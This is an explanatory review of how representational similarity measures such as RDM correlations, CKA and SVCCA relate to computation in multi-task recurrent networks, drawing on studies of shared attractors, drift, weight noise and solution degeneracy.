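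Networks trained on a single feature did not generally preserve the others well. For example, an object's category was of little use in a network trained only to compare locations. But in networks trained on several features, decoders recovered even the currently irrelevant features with over 85% accuracy. When any feature could be relevant on another trial, a network seems to retain them all, even though the cue already indicates which one is relevant on the current trial.

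Decoders transferred well from one task to another in plain networks but poorly in GRUs and LSTMs. This suggests that the tasks shared most of the directions that encode an object's features in the plain networks. The GRUs and LSTMs still encoded the features, because decoders trained and tested within the same task worked. These networks may have moved the features to new directions, or the cue may have added a constant signal that pushed the states across the decoder's boundary. Subtracting each task's mean before decoding would help distinguish these explanations.

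Gates could plausibly explain the difference, because the cue can affect them as well as the units' inputs. A cue that closes the gates of one group of units and opens those of another would move the same features to new directions. This doesn't mean that gated networks must use separate codes. The study tested only one family of tasks and did not examine whether the result holds for larger networks.

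Some of these tasks are harder to compare because they require the network to use an object at different times. The code for an object changed as newer objects arrived, and partly returned to its original form when the network had to use the object. A network looking back one step needs an object sooner than a network looking back three steps, so at a given moment their hidden states may differ because one network is retrieving the object while the other is only storing it.

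### Earlier evidence for shared and separate tasks

Modern work on many-task recurrent networks began with Yang, Joglekar and colleagues' *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019). They trained single networks on 20 tasks that involved memory, decision-making, categorization or suppressing a habitual response. Each network had 256 recurrent units, according to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reused the design. The network's inputs included two rings of 32 units for stimulus directions, and another ring of 32 units gave the response direction.

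Yang and colleagues found that the units formed clusters, each of which was active mainly in certain tasks. They measured this with the variance of each unit's activity across stimuli. If V_A and V_B are a unit's variances in tasks A and B, its fractional task variance is

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A unit scores 1 if it responds to the stimuli only in task A, −1 if it responds to them only in task B, and 0 if its variance is equal in both. A constant task signal does not affect the score because it adds no variance across stimuli. In the four-input example, moving the features to new directions gives four units a score of 1 and the other four −1.

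The networks also represented tasks compositionally, so they could perform some tasks when given a combination of the cues for others. For example, if the difference between two cues means "respond in the opposite direction", adding that difference to a third cue can reverse the response in the third task too. This is evidence that related tasks differ in consistent ways. However, the measure concerns relationships among tasks, so it does not establish that each stimulus keeps the same representation across them.

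Turner and Barak, in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), studied when tasks share a representation that their inputs and outputs don't force them to share. Each task had its own input and output channel, with no separate task cue. The tasks required different attractors, which are sets of states that nearby states move towards. An attractor can be a single fixed point (a hidden state that stays the same while the input is constant), a line of such points or a limit cycle. For example, a network can remember one of two values by settling at one of two fixed points, and a continuous value by settling somewhere along a line.

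The researchers trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks under two conditions. In the "gated" condition, training considered only the current task's output, though the networks had no gates. In the "orthogonal" condition, the other task's output also had to stay at zero. The gated condition led to overlapping attractors, and tasks that needed the same kind of attractor shared it completely. The orthogonal condition led to separate attractors.

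The required output changed the representation, as in the study by Shao and colleagues, but here the reason is clearer. If the two tasks used the same hidden state, the inactive output could stay at zero only if its readout weights gave no response to that state. Leaving the inactive output out of the training loss removes this reason for the tasks to use different hidden states.

Turner and Barak explain the sharing by the order in which attractors form during training. Initially, all states decay to zero. Once training creates an attractor for one task, the recurrent connections also pull the other task's states towards it. If that attractor can serve both tasks, training is less likely to create a second. When they started from networks with separate attractors and retrained them in the gated condition, the attractors remained separate, so sharing is a bias and not a requirement.

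To measure the overlap, they trained a linear classifier to tell which task a hidden state came from. It failed in nearly all the networks from the gated condition. This is good evidence against a large constant signal for each task, which would make classification easy. But a linear classifier would also fail if the features moved to new directions and both sets of states stayed centred on the same point, as in the four-input example. The plots of the hidden states support the interpretation that the tasks shared an attractor.

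Another experiment used six tasks in which the network received a value v and had to output a function of it, such as v, 1 − v or v⁴. All six tasks shared one line of near-fixed points. Tasks occupied more similar parts of the line when their functions had similar steepness, and similarity in steepness predicted this overlap better than the difference between their outputs did. For example, v and 1 − v are equally steep everywhere but give opposite answers at the ends of the range. Because each task has its own readout, one set of hidden states can supply both answers. The overlap measure compared the parts of the line that the tasks occupied, regardless of whether the same v led to the same place. Overlap could therefore be high even if one task reversed the order of the inputs along the line. Such a reversal would leave the RDM unchanged but lower the pattern correlations.

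Driscoll and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on 15 tasks reused parts of their dynamics, and called these parts dynamical motifs. Turner and Barak list attractors, decision boundaries and rotations among them. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes two of the tasks, both of which require the network to remember an angle after the stimulus disappears. One requires a response at that angle and the other a response in the opposite direction. The network could use the same attractor to store the angle in both tasks and change only how it prepares the response.

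Two tasks can therefore be similar in one part of a trial and different in another. A correlation averaged over the whole trial might be moderate when the delay periods match closely but the responses do not match at all. A motif describes how states evolve, so finding the same kind of motif in two tasks does not by itself imply a high pattern correlation. Driscoll and colleagues also tested the role of the motifs by perturbing the networks and training them on new tasks.

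Brain recordings provide a direct comparison with these networks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch among three related tasks. They found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented relevant information in several tasks, but that each task engaged them differently. Tasks can therefore share a subspace even when activity depends on the task, and pattern correlations would fall if the amount of activity along each direction changed between tasks.

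Separation can also occur between items within one task. In *Representing Context and Priority in Working Memory* (2024), Wan, Ardalan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember two orientations and report the one selected by a cue. The networks stored the first and second items in orthogonal subspaces. Within each subspace, selected and unselected items occupied different layers. The separation into subspaces resembles a move to new directions, and the separation into layers resembles a constant signal that shifts all the orientations together. One network can use both kinds of separation at once.

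### Units and subspaces under different activation functions

The clusters that Yang and colleagues found depend on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. Their main networks used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and close to zero for strongly negative inputs. A cue can therefore nearly silence a unit by inhibiting it. In a tanh unit, strong inhibition instead produces activity close to −1. Yang and colleagues did not find the same clusters in tanh networks and suggested studying those networks through the space of hidden states.

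Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this for networks trained on 11 of the tasks. They tested whether two tasks depend on separate directions even when every unit takes part in both. For example, suppose a feature a, equal to +1 or −1, produces the state (a, a) in task A and (a, −a) in task B in a two-unit network. Each unit has the same variance in both tasks, so its fractional task variance is zero. But the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so the cosine similarity between the states for the same input is also zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each task its own coordinate.

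The researchers learned such transformations from the hidden states. They divided the transformed coordinates into one block for task A, one for task B and one for everything else, and chose the transformation so that a linear readout could perform each task from its own block. They then ran the network with one block set to zero at every time step. If removing block A harms task A but not task B, and removing block B does the opposite, the result is a double dissociation. Their double-dissociation index measures how selective the damage is, and a score of 0 indicates no dissociation.

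The main comparison involved two tasks with little in common. One required the network to respond in the direction opposite a single stimulus, and the other required it to choose the stronger of two stimuli.

| Measure | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Index for separate groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index after a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

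By damaging the tanh networks, Saha and colleagues found that the two tasks were partly separable after a rotation of the units' activities. This is stronger evidence than a difference in activity alone. The separation was not apparent from individual units, and a search for better groups of units, without mixing their activities, raised the index only to 0.08.

The index does not identify what happened to the representation of a particular stimulus. The tasks used different arrangements of stimuli, so they lack the complete set of matching inputs needed to compute an RDM correlation. The researchers also chose this pair because the tasks had no computational requirements in common. Tasks that both require the network to remember the same line might be harder to separate. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about measures based on single units, because changing softplus to tanh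 more than halved the number of specialised units while much of the separation between subspaces remained.

### The scale of the initial weights

A network's starting weights can also affect how its tasks appear to be arranged. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. With large initial weights, training tends to leave the hidden states close to where they started (lazy learning), while with small ones, the network has to build more of its representation during training (rich learning).

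The networks learned the positions of six plants on a dial, then those of six new plants, and then returned to the first set. Within each task, a fixed angle separated each plant's summer and winter positions. Depending on the condition, this angle was the same in both tasks, slightly different or very different. The researchers compared a single network of 50 tanh units with a modular one that sent the two tasks to separate groups of 25 units. They ran both on 305 training schedules from an experiment with people.

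Smaller initial weights produced hidden states that varied along fewer dimensions, as measured by the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Smaller weights also made the single network more likely to forget the first task when the second used a very different angle. The modular network retained the first task well at every scale of initial weights.

When the initial weights were large, the angles between subspaces varied little with task similarity in either type of network. When the initial weights were small, the angles in the modular network were small if the rule stayed the same, intermediate if it changed slightly and large if it changed a lot. The single network showed a weaker version of this pattern. A study that tested only one size of initial weights could therefore give a misleading picture of how task similarity affects the geometry.

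The angles in the modular network are hard to interpret. According to the paper's equations, an input from one task leaves the other task's module at zero, so the hidden states for the two tasks should be orthogonal at every scale, however similar the rules are. Korte and colleagues grouped the states by the "feature" associated with each stimulus, a term they use elsewhere for summer and winter, so the angles may reflect something other than separation between the tasks. Their single-network results do not have this routing problem.

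The second task also used new plants, so the study can't show whether one input keeps its representation when the task changes. Even a large angle could result from the different inputs. The researchers also acknowledge that the initial scale affects the whole course of learning as well as the number of dimensions, so the experiment does not isolate dimensionality as the cause.

### Drift during later learning

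A network's hidden states can change considerably between two recordings even when it performs the same task on the same inputs. Neuroscientists call this representational drift when behaviour stays stable. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) measured it in recurrent networks that learned 18 of Yang and colleagues' tasks one after another. After each task, they recorded the hidden states again on the same trials from the first task.

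Networks given ordinary sequential training, which used only examples of the current task, largely forgot the earlier tasks. When training also included replay, which mixed in 300 stored trials from each earlier task, the networks scored at least 95% on almost every earlier task at every stage. Each result is an average over ten networks.

The hidden states drifted even with replay. Si and Qin correlated four parts of the recordings:

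| Activity compared | Values in each correlation | Correlation after 17 more tasks, with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity over the trial | One per unit | About 0.63 |
| Whole trajectory | One per unit and time step | 0.59 |
| All units at one time step | One per unit | Between 0.43 and 0.59 |
| One unit's activity over time | One per time step | About 0.43 |

The third row is a pattern correlation between two stages of training instead of two task conditions. The correlation fell by more than 0.4 even though the input, task cue and required output were the same and the network still performed the task well. If a researcher had recorded the first task early in training and a different task at the end, drift could have accounted for much of any apparent difference between the tasks.

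Si and Qin interpret the order of the rows as evidence that average activity is more stable than the timing of individual units, but the measures are not quite equivalent. Units differ in their typical activity, and if these differences persist through training, they raise the correlations in the first three rows. Correlating one unit's activity over time removes its average. For example, if a unit's activity rises during the trial at one stage of training and falls by the same amount at another, its average can stay the same while the correlation between the two time courses drops to −1.

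These correlations do not show which internal change caused the drift. The features might have moved to new directions, or the network might have added a signal common to all trials or lost some irrelevant information. The high accuracy rules out the loss of anything essential to the task. Hidden states from the same period of a trial remained more similar across stages than those from different periods, so replay preserved some of the trial's temporal organisation.

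The method used to protect old tasks seems to affect how much their representations drift, but most of the evidence comes from image-recognition networks without recurrence. In these networks, Si and Qin also tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With a strong penalty, the hidden activity barely changed, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. Another method, which trained the network to keep its old outputs, produced an intermediate amount of drift. Measured with CKA, the relationships among images in these networks were much more stable than the activity patterns for individual images, as we'd expect if part of the drift consisted of rotations or shifts.

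They tested whether drift and new learning were connected by penalizing changes to the first task's representations during replay. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. This doesn't establish that drift helps learning, because the penalty could have restricted useful changes other than drift. Neither of the other two methods learned the 18 tasks reliably in recurrent networks, and it is unknown whether they would produce the same order of drift there.

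## Does a lower correlation mean a different computation?

A lower correlation does not by itself mean a different computation, because two networks can produce identical outputs even when the distances between their hidden states are quite different. "Computation" can also mean the outputs a network gives for its inputs, the mechanism that produces them, or the information a readout can get from its hidden states. The correlation can drop whether or not any of these has changed.

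When a cue switches the task, the required outputs usually change too, so we know that the network computes a different function. We don't yet know whether it also processes the stimulus differently on the way to the output. Cases where the outputs stay the same help answer this, because a change in outputs can't explain a lower correlation there.

### Identical outputs from different distances

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this problem in two-layer linear networks, which have no recurrence. The input weights W₁ turn an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the readout weights W₂ turn that into an output, y = W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁ and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

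(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so it stays the same for every possible input. But the hidden activity is now Qh. If the columns of H hold the activity for each input, the table of dot products between inputs changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. A rotation or reflection has QᵀQ = I and leaves this table alone. Stretching or shearing the hidden space generally changes it, and changes the RDM as well.

For example, suppose a network has three inputs and must turn on a different output for each. Each input activates one hidden unit, which connects to the matching output. If Q triples the first unit's activity and divides the third's by three, the result is the second network in this table.

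| Input | Activity, first network | Readout weight | Activity, second network | Readout weight | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 1/2 | (0, 2, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 1/3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the first network, the squared distance is 5 between inputs 1 and 2, 10 between inputs 1 and 3, and 13 between inputs 2 and 3. In the second network, these distances are 13, 10 and 5. The correlation between their RDMs is −0.96, although the two networks give identical outputs and every pattern correlation is 1.

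The same substitution works in a linear recurrent network if the recurrent weights change from U to QUQ⁻¹. It mostly fails in a tanh network, because tanh(Qh) equals Q tanh(h) only in special cases, such as when Q reorders units or flips their signs, and those changes preserve Euclidean distances. In any recurrent network, however, we can add units that receive the stimulus and the task cue but send nothing to the original units or to the readout. This can change the RDM of the whole network a great deal without changing its outputs.

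This second method matters more for a network that switches tasks, because its readout weights are the same under every cue and cannot compensate for Q. In the eight-unit example, suppose the hidden state is h = a u + b v in task A and

h = a u + b v + 2ab w

in task B, where the readout ignores w. The network still stores a and b exactly as before. But the product ab differs between inputs that differ in one feature and is the same for inputs that differ in both, so the squared distances change from 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8 to 40, 40, 16, 16, 40, 40. The RDM correlation is −1. The pattern correlation is 0.58, and subtracting each task's mean doesn't raise it, because the extra activity averages to zero over the four inputs.

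Whether task B involves a different computation depends on what counts as different. In task B, the network also computes the product of the two features, but it doesn't use the product in its output at that step. A decoder for a or b trained in task A would still work perfectly in task B.

### When the outputs determine the geometry

A lower correlation implies a different function if only one RDM is compatible with each function. Braun and colleagues worked out when this holds in their two-layer networks. They divided the weights that minimise the training error into four types of solution, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

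| Solution | What else it minimises | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

In one demonstration of how much freedom the general solutions have, a network trained to report where items belong in a hierarchy was given weights that arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. The network still made no errors. Its similarity matrix was highly structured, but the structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

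A single hidden unit shows why minimising the weights removes this freedom. Suppose its input weight w₁ and readout weight w₂ must multiply to s. Every solution has the form w₁ = q√s and w₂ = √s/q, so the sum of squares is s(q² + 1/q²). This is smallest when q is 1 or −1, so the two weights must have the same size. Only their shared sign is free, and reversing it doesn't change any distances.

The general case works the same way. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, where S holds the amounts of stretching along a set of perpendicular directions. The minimum weight-norm solutions are

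W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R can be any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. With the inputs in the columns of X, the hidden similarity matrix is

XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X = XᵀV√S RᵀR √S VᵀX = XᵀVSVᵀX

R cancels because RᵀR = I. What remains depends only on the training data, so two minimum weight-norm networks can have different Euclidean RDMs only if they were trained on different data.

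The rule applies only when both networks have the same type of solution. Minimum weight-norm networks reflect a mixture of the input statistics and the targets, while minimum representation-norm networks in the hierarchy task reflected the hierarchy itself. RSA therefore gave imperfect scores between these two types even when they computed the same function. Scores involving a least-squares solution varied unpredictably as Braun and colleagues changed the weights without changing the function.

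They also asked which practical pressures would push a network towards a unique geometry. Input noise does not have this effect. If x becomes x + ξ, the output error is W₂W₁ξ, which depends only on the product of the weights, and Q cancels from that product. Good performance on new data does not have this effect either, for a similar reason.

Noise in the weights is different. If random errors E₁ and E₂ are added to the weights, the output changes by

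E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x

The first term grows with the hidden activity and the second with the readout weights, so a network that minimises the expected error must keep both small and therefore adopt a minimum representation-norm solution. In the three-input example, the squared activities and readout weights add up to 15.4 in both networks. The smallest possible total is 6, reached when every activity and every weight equals 1. All the distances are then equal, so a network that minimised the expected error under weight noise would have neither of the RDMs in the example.

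These proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network of 1,024 rectified linear units (ReLUs). They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity for 1,024 images so that it formed a picture of two elephants, while preserving the predicted digit for every training image. In other experiments, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing connections, all without changing the outputs. All three changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication increased sensitivity the least because some of the noise averaged out.

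Training may lead to small weights even without an explicit penalty, particularly if the initial weights are small. A unique geometry is therefore more plausible in practice than one would expect from the elephant examples, but researchers would need to check this in their own networks. Even a small penalty on the weights doesn't guarantee a unique geometry, because training trades the penalty off against the error.

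### Nearly equal outputs

Trained networks rarely have identical outputs, and small differences in output allow their hidden states to differ more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that assign probabilities to a set of labels. Such a network gives each input a vector f(x) and each label a vector g(y), and a label's probability is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

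If two of these networks assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then one network's f(x) is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The RDMs can still differ, because the transformation may stretch the space. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, even the linear relation can fail.

The proof constructs two networks that group inputs into the same clusters, one per label, but arrange the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident in the same answers, so their probabilities converge. The arrangement of the clusters doesn't change, and no linear transformation turns one network's arrangement into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks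 had more similar representations.

In tasks such as sorting lines into categories, a network can reach nearly perfect accuracy as long as the categories are well separated. If two networks both reach 99% accuracy, we learn little from that about how they arrange the lines within or between categories.

### A ring of four neurons

The transformations so far can seem contrived because nothing in the task suggests them. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found a more natural case, in which all the neurons merely shift their preferred stimuli by the same angle.

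Their simplest example encodes a direction x on a circle with four neurons, whose preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between x and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. For φ between 0 and 90°, the responses to two neighbouring test stimuli are:

- 0°: (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ)
- 90°: (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0)

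Both patterns have length 1, and their dot product is sin φ cos φ. At φ = 0, each stimulus activates a single neuron, and the similarity is 0. At φ = 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with its neighbour, and the similarity rises to 0.5. Opposite stimuli always have a similarity of 0.

Turning the preferred directions loses no information. Subtracting the activity of opposite neurons undoes the effect of setting negative values to zero, so h₁ − h₃ and h₂ − h₄ are the coordinates of x along axes rotated by φ. A linear readout can rotate them back:

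x₁ = cos φ (h₁ − h₃) − sin φ (h₂ − h₄)

x₂ = sin φ (h₁ − h₃) + cos φ (h₂ − h₄)

With only four test stimuli, an RDM correlation can fail to show this change. The squared distance between neighbours falls from 2 to 1 as φ goes from 0 to 45°, while the squared distance between opposite stimuli stays at 2. Any two RDMs with φ strictly between 0 and 90° are therefore linear functions of each other, and their Pearson correlation is 1. At φ = 0 all the distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. But with eight test directions, 45° apart, the correlation between the squared-distance RDMs at φ = 0 and φ = 45° is 0.66. Some pairs 90° apart become more similar while others become less similar.

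Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give conditions under which the original and rotated codes are functionally the same. Rotating all the stimuli must leave their distribution unchanged, rotating a stimulus must rotate the correct answer in the same way, and rotating the network's answer and the correct answer together must leave the penalty for an error unchanged. The readout must then rotate with the code, unless the correct answer doesn't depend on the rotation. When these conditions hold, the expected error is exactly the same for every φ. The RDM is guaranteed to stay the same only if turning the preferred stimuli acts on the hidden states as a rotation or reflection, which it doesn't here.

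Reporting an exact direction satisfies the condition if all directions are equally common, but sorting directions by a fixed boundary does not, because rotating the stimuli moves some of them across it. So when comparing a memory task with a category task, we can't assume that a difference in preferred directions is irrelevant to both. A network with one fixed readout also can't rotate its code freely when the cue changes, because the direction it reports would be wrong by the same angle.

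The effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows, if each still responds to half the circle. For n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity varies by (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. The effect remains large if the neurons also become more narrowly tuned. Training can preserve it too. In networks of 15 neurons, a penalty on activity silenced all but four, and noisy training sometimes aligned the neurons into four groups.

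Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth tested the idea on images by training 1,000 two-layer networks to reproduce rotated versions of a handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA between pairs of networks fell as the difference in φ grew (r = −0.91), but the error in reproducing the image had no clear relation to φ (r = 0.03). Although none of these networks was recurrent, the results show that ordinary training can produce large differences in similarity scores with no corresponding difference in performance. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth think sensitivity to φ can be desirable, because a researcher may want to distinguish a code with one neuron per stimulus from a code that mixes stimuli.

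### What recurrent networks have shown

In recurrent networks, researchers can also compare the geometry of the hidden states with the mechanism that updates them. An early large study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained plain networks and three gated types. It combined these four architectures with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, giving 96 configurations. With 30 seeds per configuration, it trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks.

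In one task, networks had to store the most recent nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. They typically stored the eight possible combinations at eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Saddle points between the corners, which attract the hidden state along some directions and repel it along others, directed the state from one corner to another when an input changed.

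The researchers measured geometry with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps the principal components with the most variance and then applies CCA. To compare mechanisms, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points. They started the network near each point 100 times and recorded how often it moved to each of the others. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function in their SVCCA scores, but their graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. So the geometry differed even though the networks stored and changed their memories in much the same way.

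Results on the other tasks were less uniform. Networks that had to produce a sine wave generally used one oscillation around a fixed point, whatever their architecture. In the third task, a cue indicated which of two noisy inputs the network had to add up over time. All the architectures held the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but the structure of that line varied with the activation function. Gated networks also spread the total over more directions than plain networks.

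The method also somewhat favoured finding a shared mechanism, because it could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points. The study discarded networks with an unusual number, which were fewer than 10%. The result is about variation among architectures, so it doesn't show how much geometry would change when one trained network receives a different cue. But it is a good reason not to infer a new mechanism from a low similarity score between, say, a GRU and a plain network. A study of such scores would also need to consider untrained networks, because some of them resembled trained networks more than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

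More recent work has found larger differences in mechanism. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 plain recurrent networks on four tasks, stopping each at a similar training error. The networks could still differ in their dynamics, and in their errors when a trial or delay lasted twice as long as in training.

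Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike across seeds but the recurrent weights less alike. Larger networks had more similar dynamics and weights when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. The factors that made dynamics more alike did not have the same effects on geometric similarity, as measured by SVCCA. Low geometric similarity therefore does not reliably indicate how much the dynamics differ, even among networks with the same architecture.

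### Forcing networks apart

Standard training may explore only a small part of what recurrent networks can do. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for other solutions in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. Their method, iterative neural similarity deflation, trains a reference network, then trains a second network on the same task with a penalty if its activity can linearly predict the reference network's. It penalizes a third network for resembling either of the first two.

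The penalty excludes activity that directly affects the output, because all the networks must produce similar outputs to solve the task. Qian and Pehlevan also decided against penalising RSA or CKA scores. A network could bring these scores close to zero by keeping the reference solution in one part of its activity and adding large, irrelevant activity elsewhere. This would change its RDM without changing its mechanism, much as in the example with the extra product ab. Predicting the reference from the new network avoids this problem, because the retained solution would still be a good predictor despite the irrelevant activity.

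They tried the method on three tasks and compared the results with 40 standard networks for each:

| Task | Standard solution | Alternative solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the cued one of two inputs | A line of fixed points for each cue | Oscillations, with no line of fixed points holding the total |
| Remember three binary values | Stable fixed points at the corners of a cube | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
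| Remember an angle | A ring of fixed points | A code that rotates during the delay |

Here the networks that differed in representation also differed in mechanism. In the first task, a linear decoder could accurately identify the cue from the standard networks, but for one alternative network, only a nonlinear decoder reached similar accuracy.

The solutions also behaved differently outside the training conditions. Standard networks usually performed better under familiar conditions. One alternative network remembered angles better when both the noise and the proportion of time spent remembering were high, but worse when that proportion was low. Another performed moderately better on very noisy inputs in the addition task. Each comparison involves only one penalised network, so it shows that such solutions exist but gives little evidence of how often training would find them.

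Together with the 2019 study, these results mean that recurrent networks with low similarity may share a mechanism or use different ones. Which is more likely depends on why the networks differ. Changing the activation function can reshape the geometry around the same fixed points, while a penalty designed to remove a solution is likely to change the fixed points too.

### Why the difference may still matter

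Two networks that give the same outputs may still differ in how well they handle noise or learn something new, because their hidden states differ. In the three-input example, suppose the networks must change their output for input 1, and training adjusts only the readout by gradient descent. If the activity is k and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηk². The first network has k = 1 and the second has k = 3. This difference in activity makes their RDMs differ, and with small steps it also makes the second network learn nine times as fast.

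The best evidence about noise from recurrent networks comes from a later paper, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026). It begins with a linear network that receives a number and must output the same number after a delay τ. Many sets of weights solve this task perfectly. Minimising the weights produces a network that holds the number in one direction throughout the delay. Minimising the total activity produces a network that passes the number through a long chain of directions, with activity that stays small until just before the response, when it grows.

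These networks differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise. Let x(t) be the hidden state for an input of 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small disturbance to each unit at time t would change the final output. The state at every moment must contain what the network needs to produce an output of 1, so q(t)·x(t) = 1 throughout the delay. Adding this up over the delay gives τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

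E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total squared activity over time and E_q is the total squared sensitivity. With a delay of 10, a network with E_x = 10 must have E_q of at least 10. Reducing E_x to 1 raises the minimum E_q to 100. Low activity therefore has a cost that is invisible in the noise-free outputs.

Feedforward linear networks can have small weights, low activity and robustness to noise at once, but in these recurrent networks the three conflict. The conditions that give two-layer networks a unique geometry therefore may not do the same for recurrent ones. Qian and Pehlevan found similar conflicts in tanh networks. As they increased the pressure to reduce activity, the stable fixed points eventually disappeared and the networks relied on brief, precisely timed activity, which made them more sensitive to noise.

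An RDM correlation would not reveal the difference in the linear network. At each time step, the network's state is the remembered number multiplied by a pattern that is the same for every input, so the distances between inputs have the same proportions in every solution. Comparing patterns across time steps would reveal the difference, because one network keeps the same pattern and the other changes it. RSA can therefore miss a difference in representation that is important for noise.

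### Sharing information without sharing geometry

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more general account of how representations relate to functions. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input.

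Two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the correct answer, because the answer is a function of the input. Representational similarity is therefore sufficient for functional similarity, but not necessary. If a task requires only feature a, one network might store both a and b while another stores only a. They are functionally similar for that task but not representationally similar, and in the eight-unit example their RDM correlation is 0.5.

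This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same representation can compute different functions, because the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues define it by the outputs a network actually gives, which also depend on its readout. Almudévar and Ortega consider what a suitable readout could obtain from the hidden states. Two networks with the same hidden states and different readouts are therefore functionally similar only in Almudévar and Ortega's sense.

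How much information a readout can obtain depends on the kind of readout. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define "usable" information relative to a set of permitted transformations. In the three-input example, a linear map converts either network's hidden states into the other's without error, so the two are equivalent if stretching the space is permitted, but different if only rotations and uniform scaling are. RSA with Euclidean distances is close to the second case.

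The paper tested these ideas on 58 image-recognition networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. When two layers could each reconstruct the other accurately, they almost always supported similar classification accuracy after a suitable transformation. Many pairs that reconstructed each other poorly also supported similar accuracy. In the fully connected networks, RSA scores (R² = 0.91) and CKA scores (R² = 0.94) closely tracked how well layers could reconstruct each other through rotation and uniform scaling. The experiments included no recurrent networks and didn't compare different architectures with each other.

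For a recurrent network that switches tasks, the architecture determines which readout to consider when comparing hidden states. A new linear decoder fitted for each task can undo any stretch or rotation of the hidden states, but the network's own fixed readout can't.

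## Does a high correlation mean the same computation?

An RDM correlation can stay high when the task changes even if the network handles its inputs differently in the two tasks. This can happen because the chosen inputs do not reveal the difference, or because the difference affects only a small share of the network's activity.

### Two systems that match on some inputs

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated the problem with two systems whose workings are fully known. Each system receives an object described by two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and turns it into an internal response. A formula called a kernel gives the dot product between the responses to any two objects. One system has a radial-basis kernel and the other a cosine kernel:

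k_radial(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

k_cosine(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The radial-basis kernel depends only on the distance between the two objects, and σ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The cosine kernel depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin, so it treats (1, 1) and (8, 8) as identical. The cosine system's responses all lie on a circle, while the radial-basis system's responses require infinitely many dimensions. In both systems, an object's similarity to itself is 1, so the squared distance between two responses is 2 − 2k. Correlating the two tables of kernel values therefore gives the same result as correlating the RDMs.

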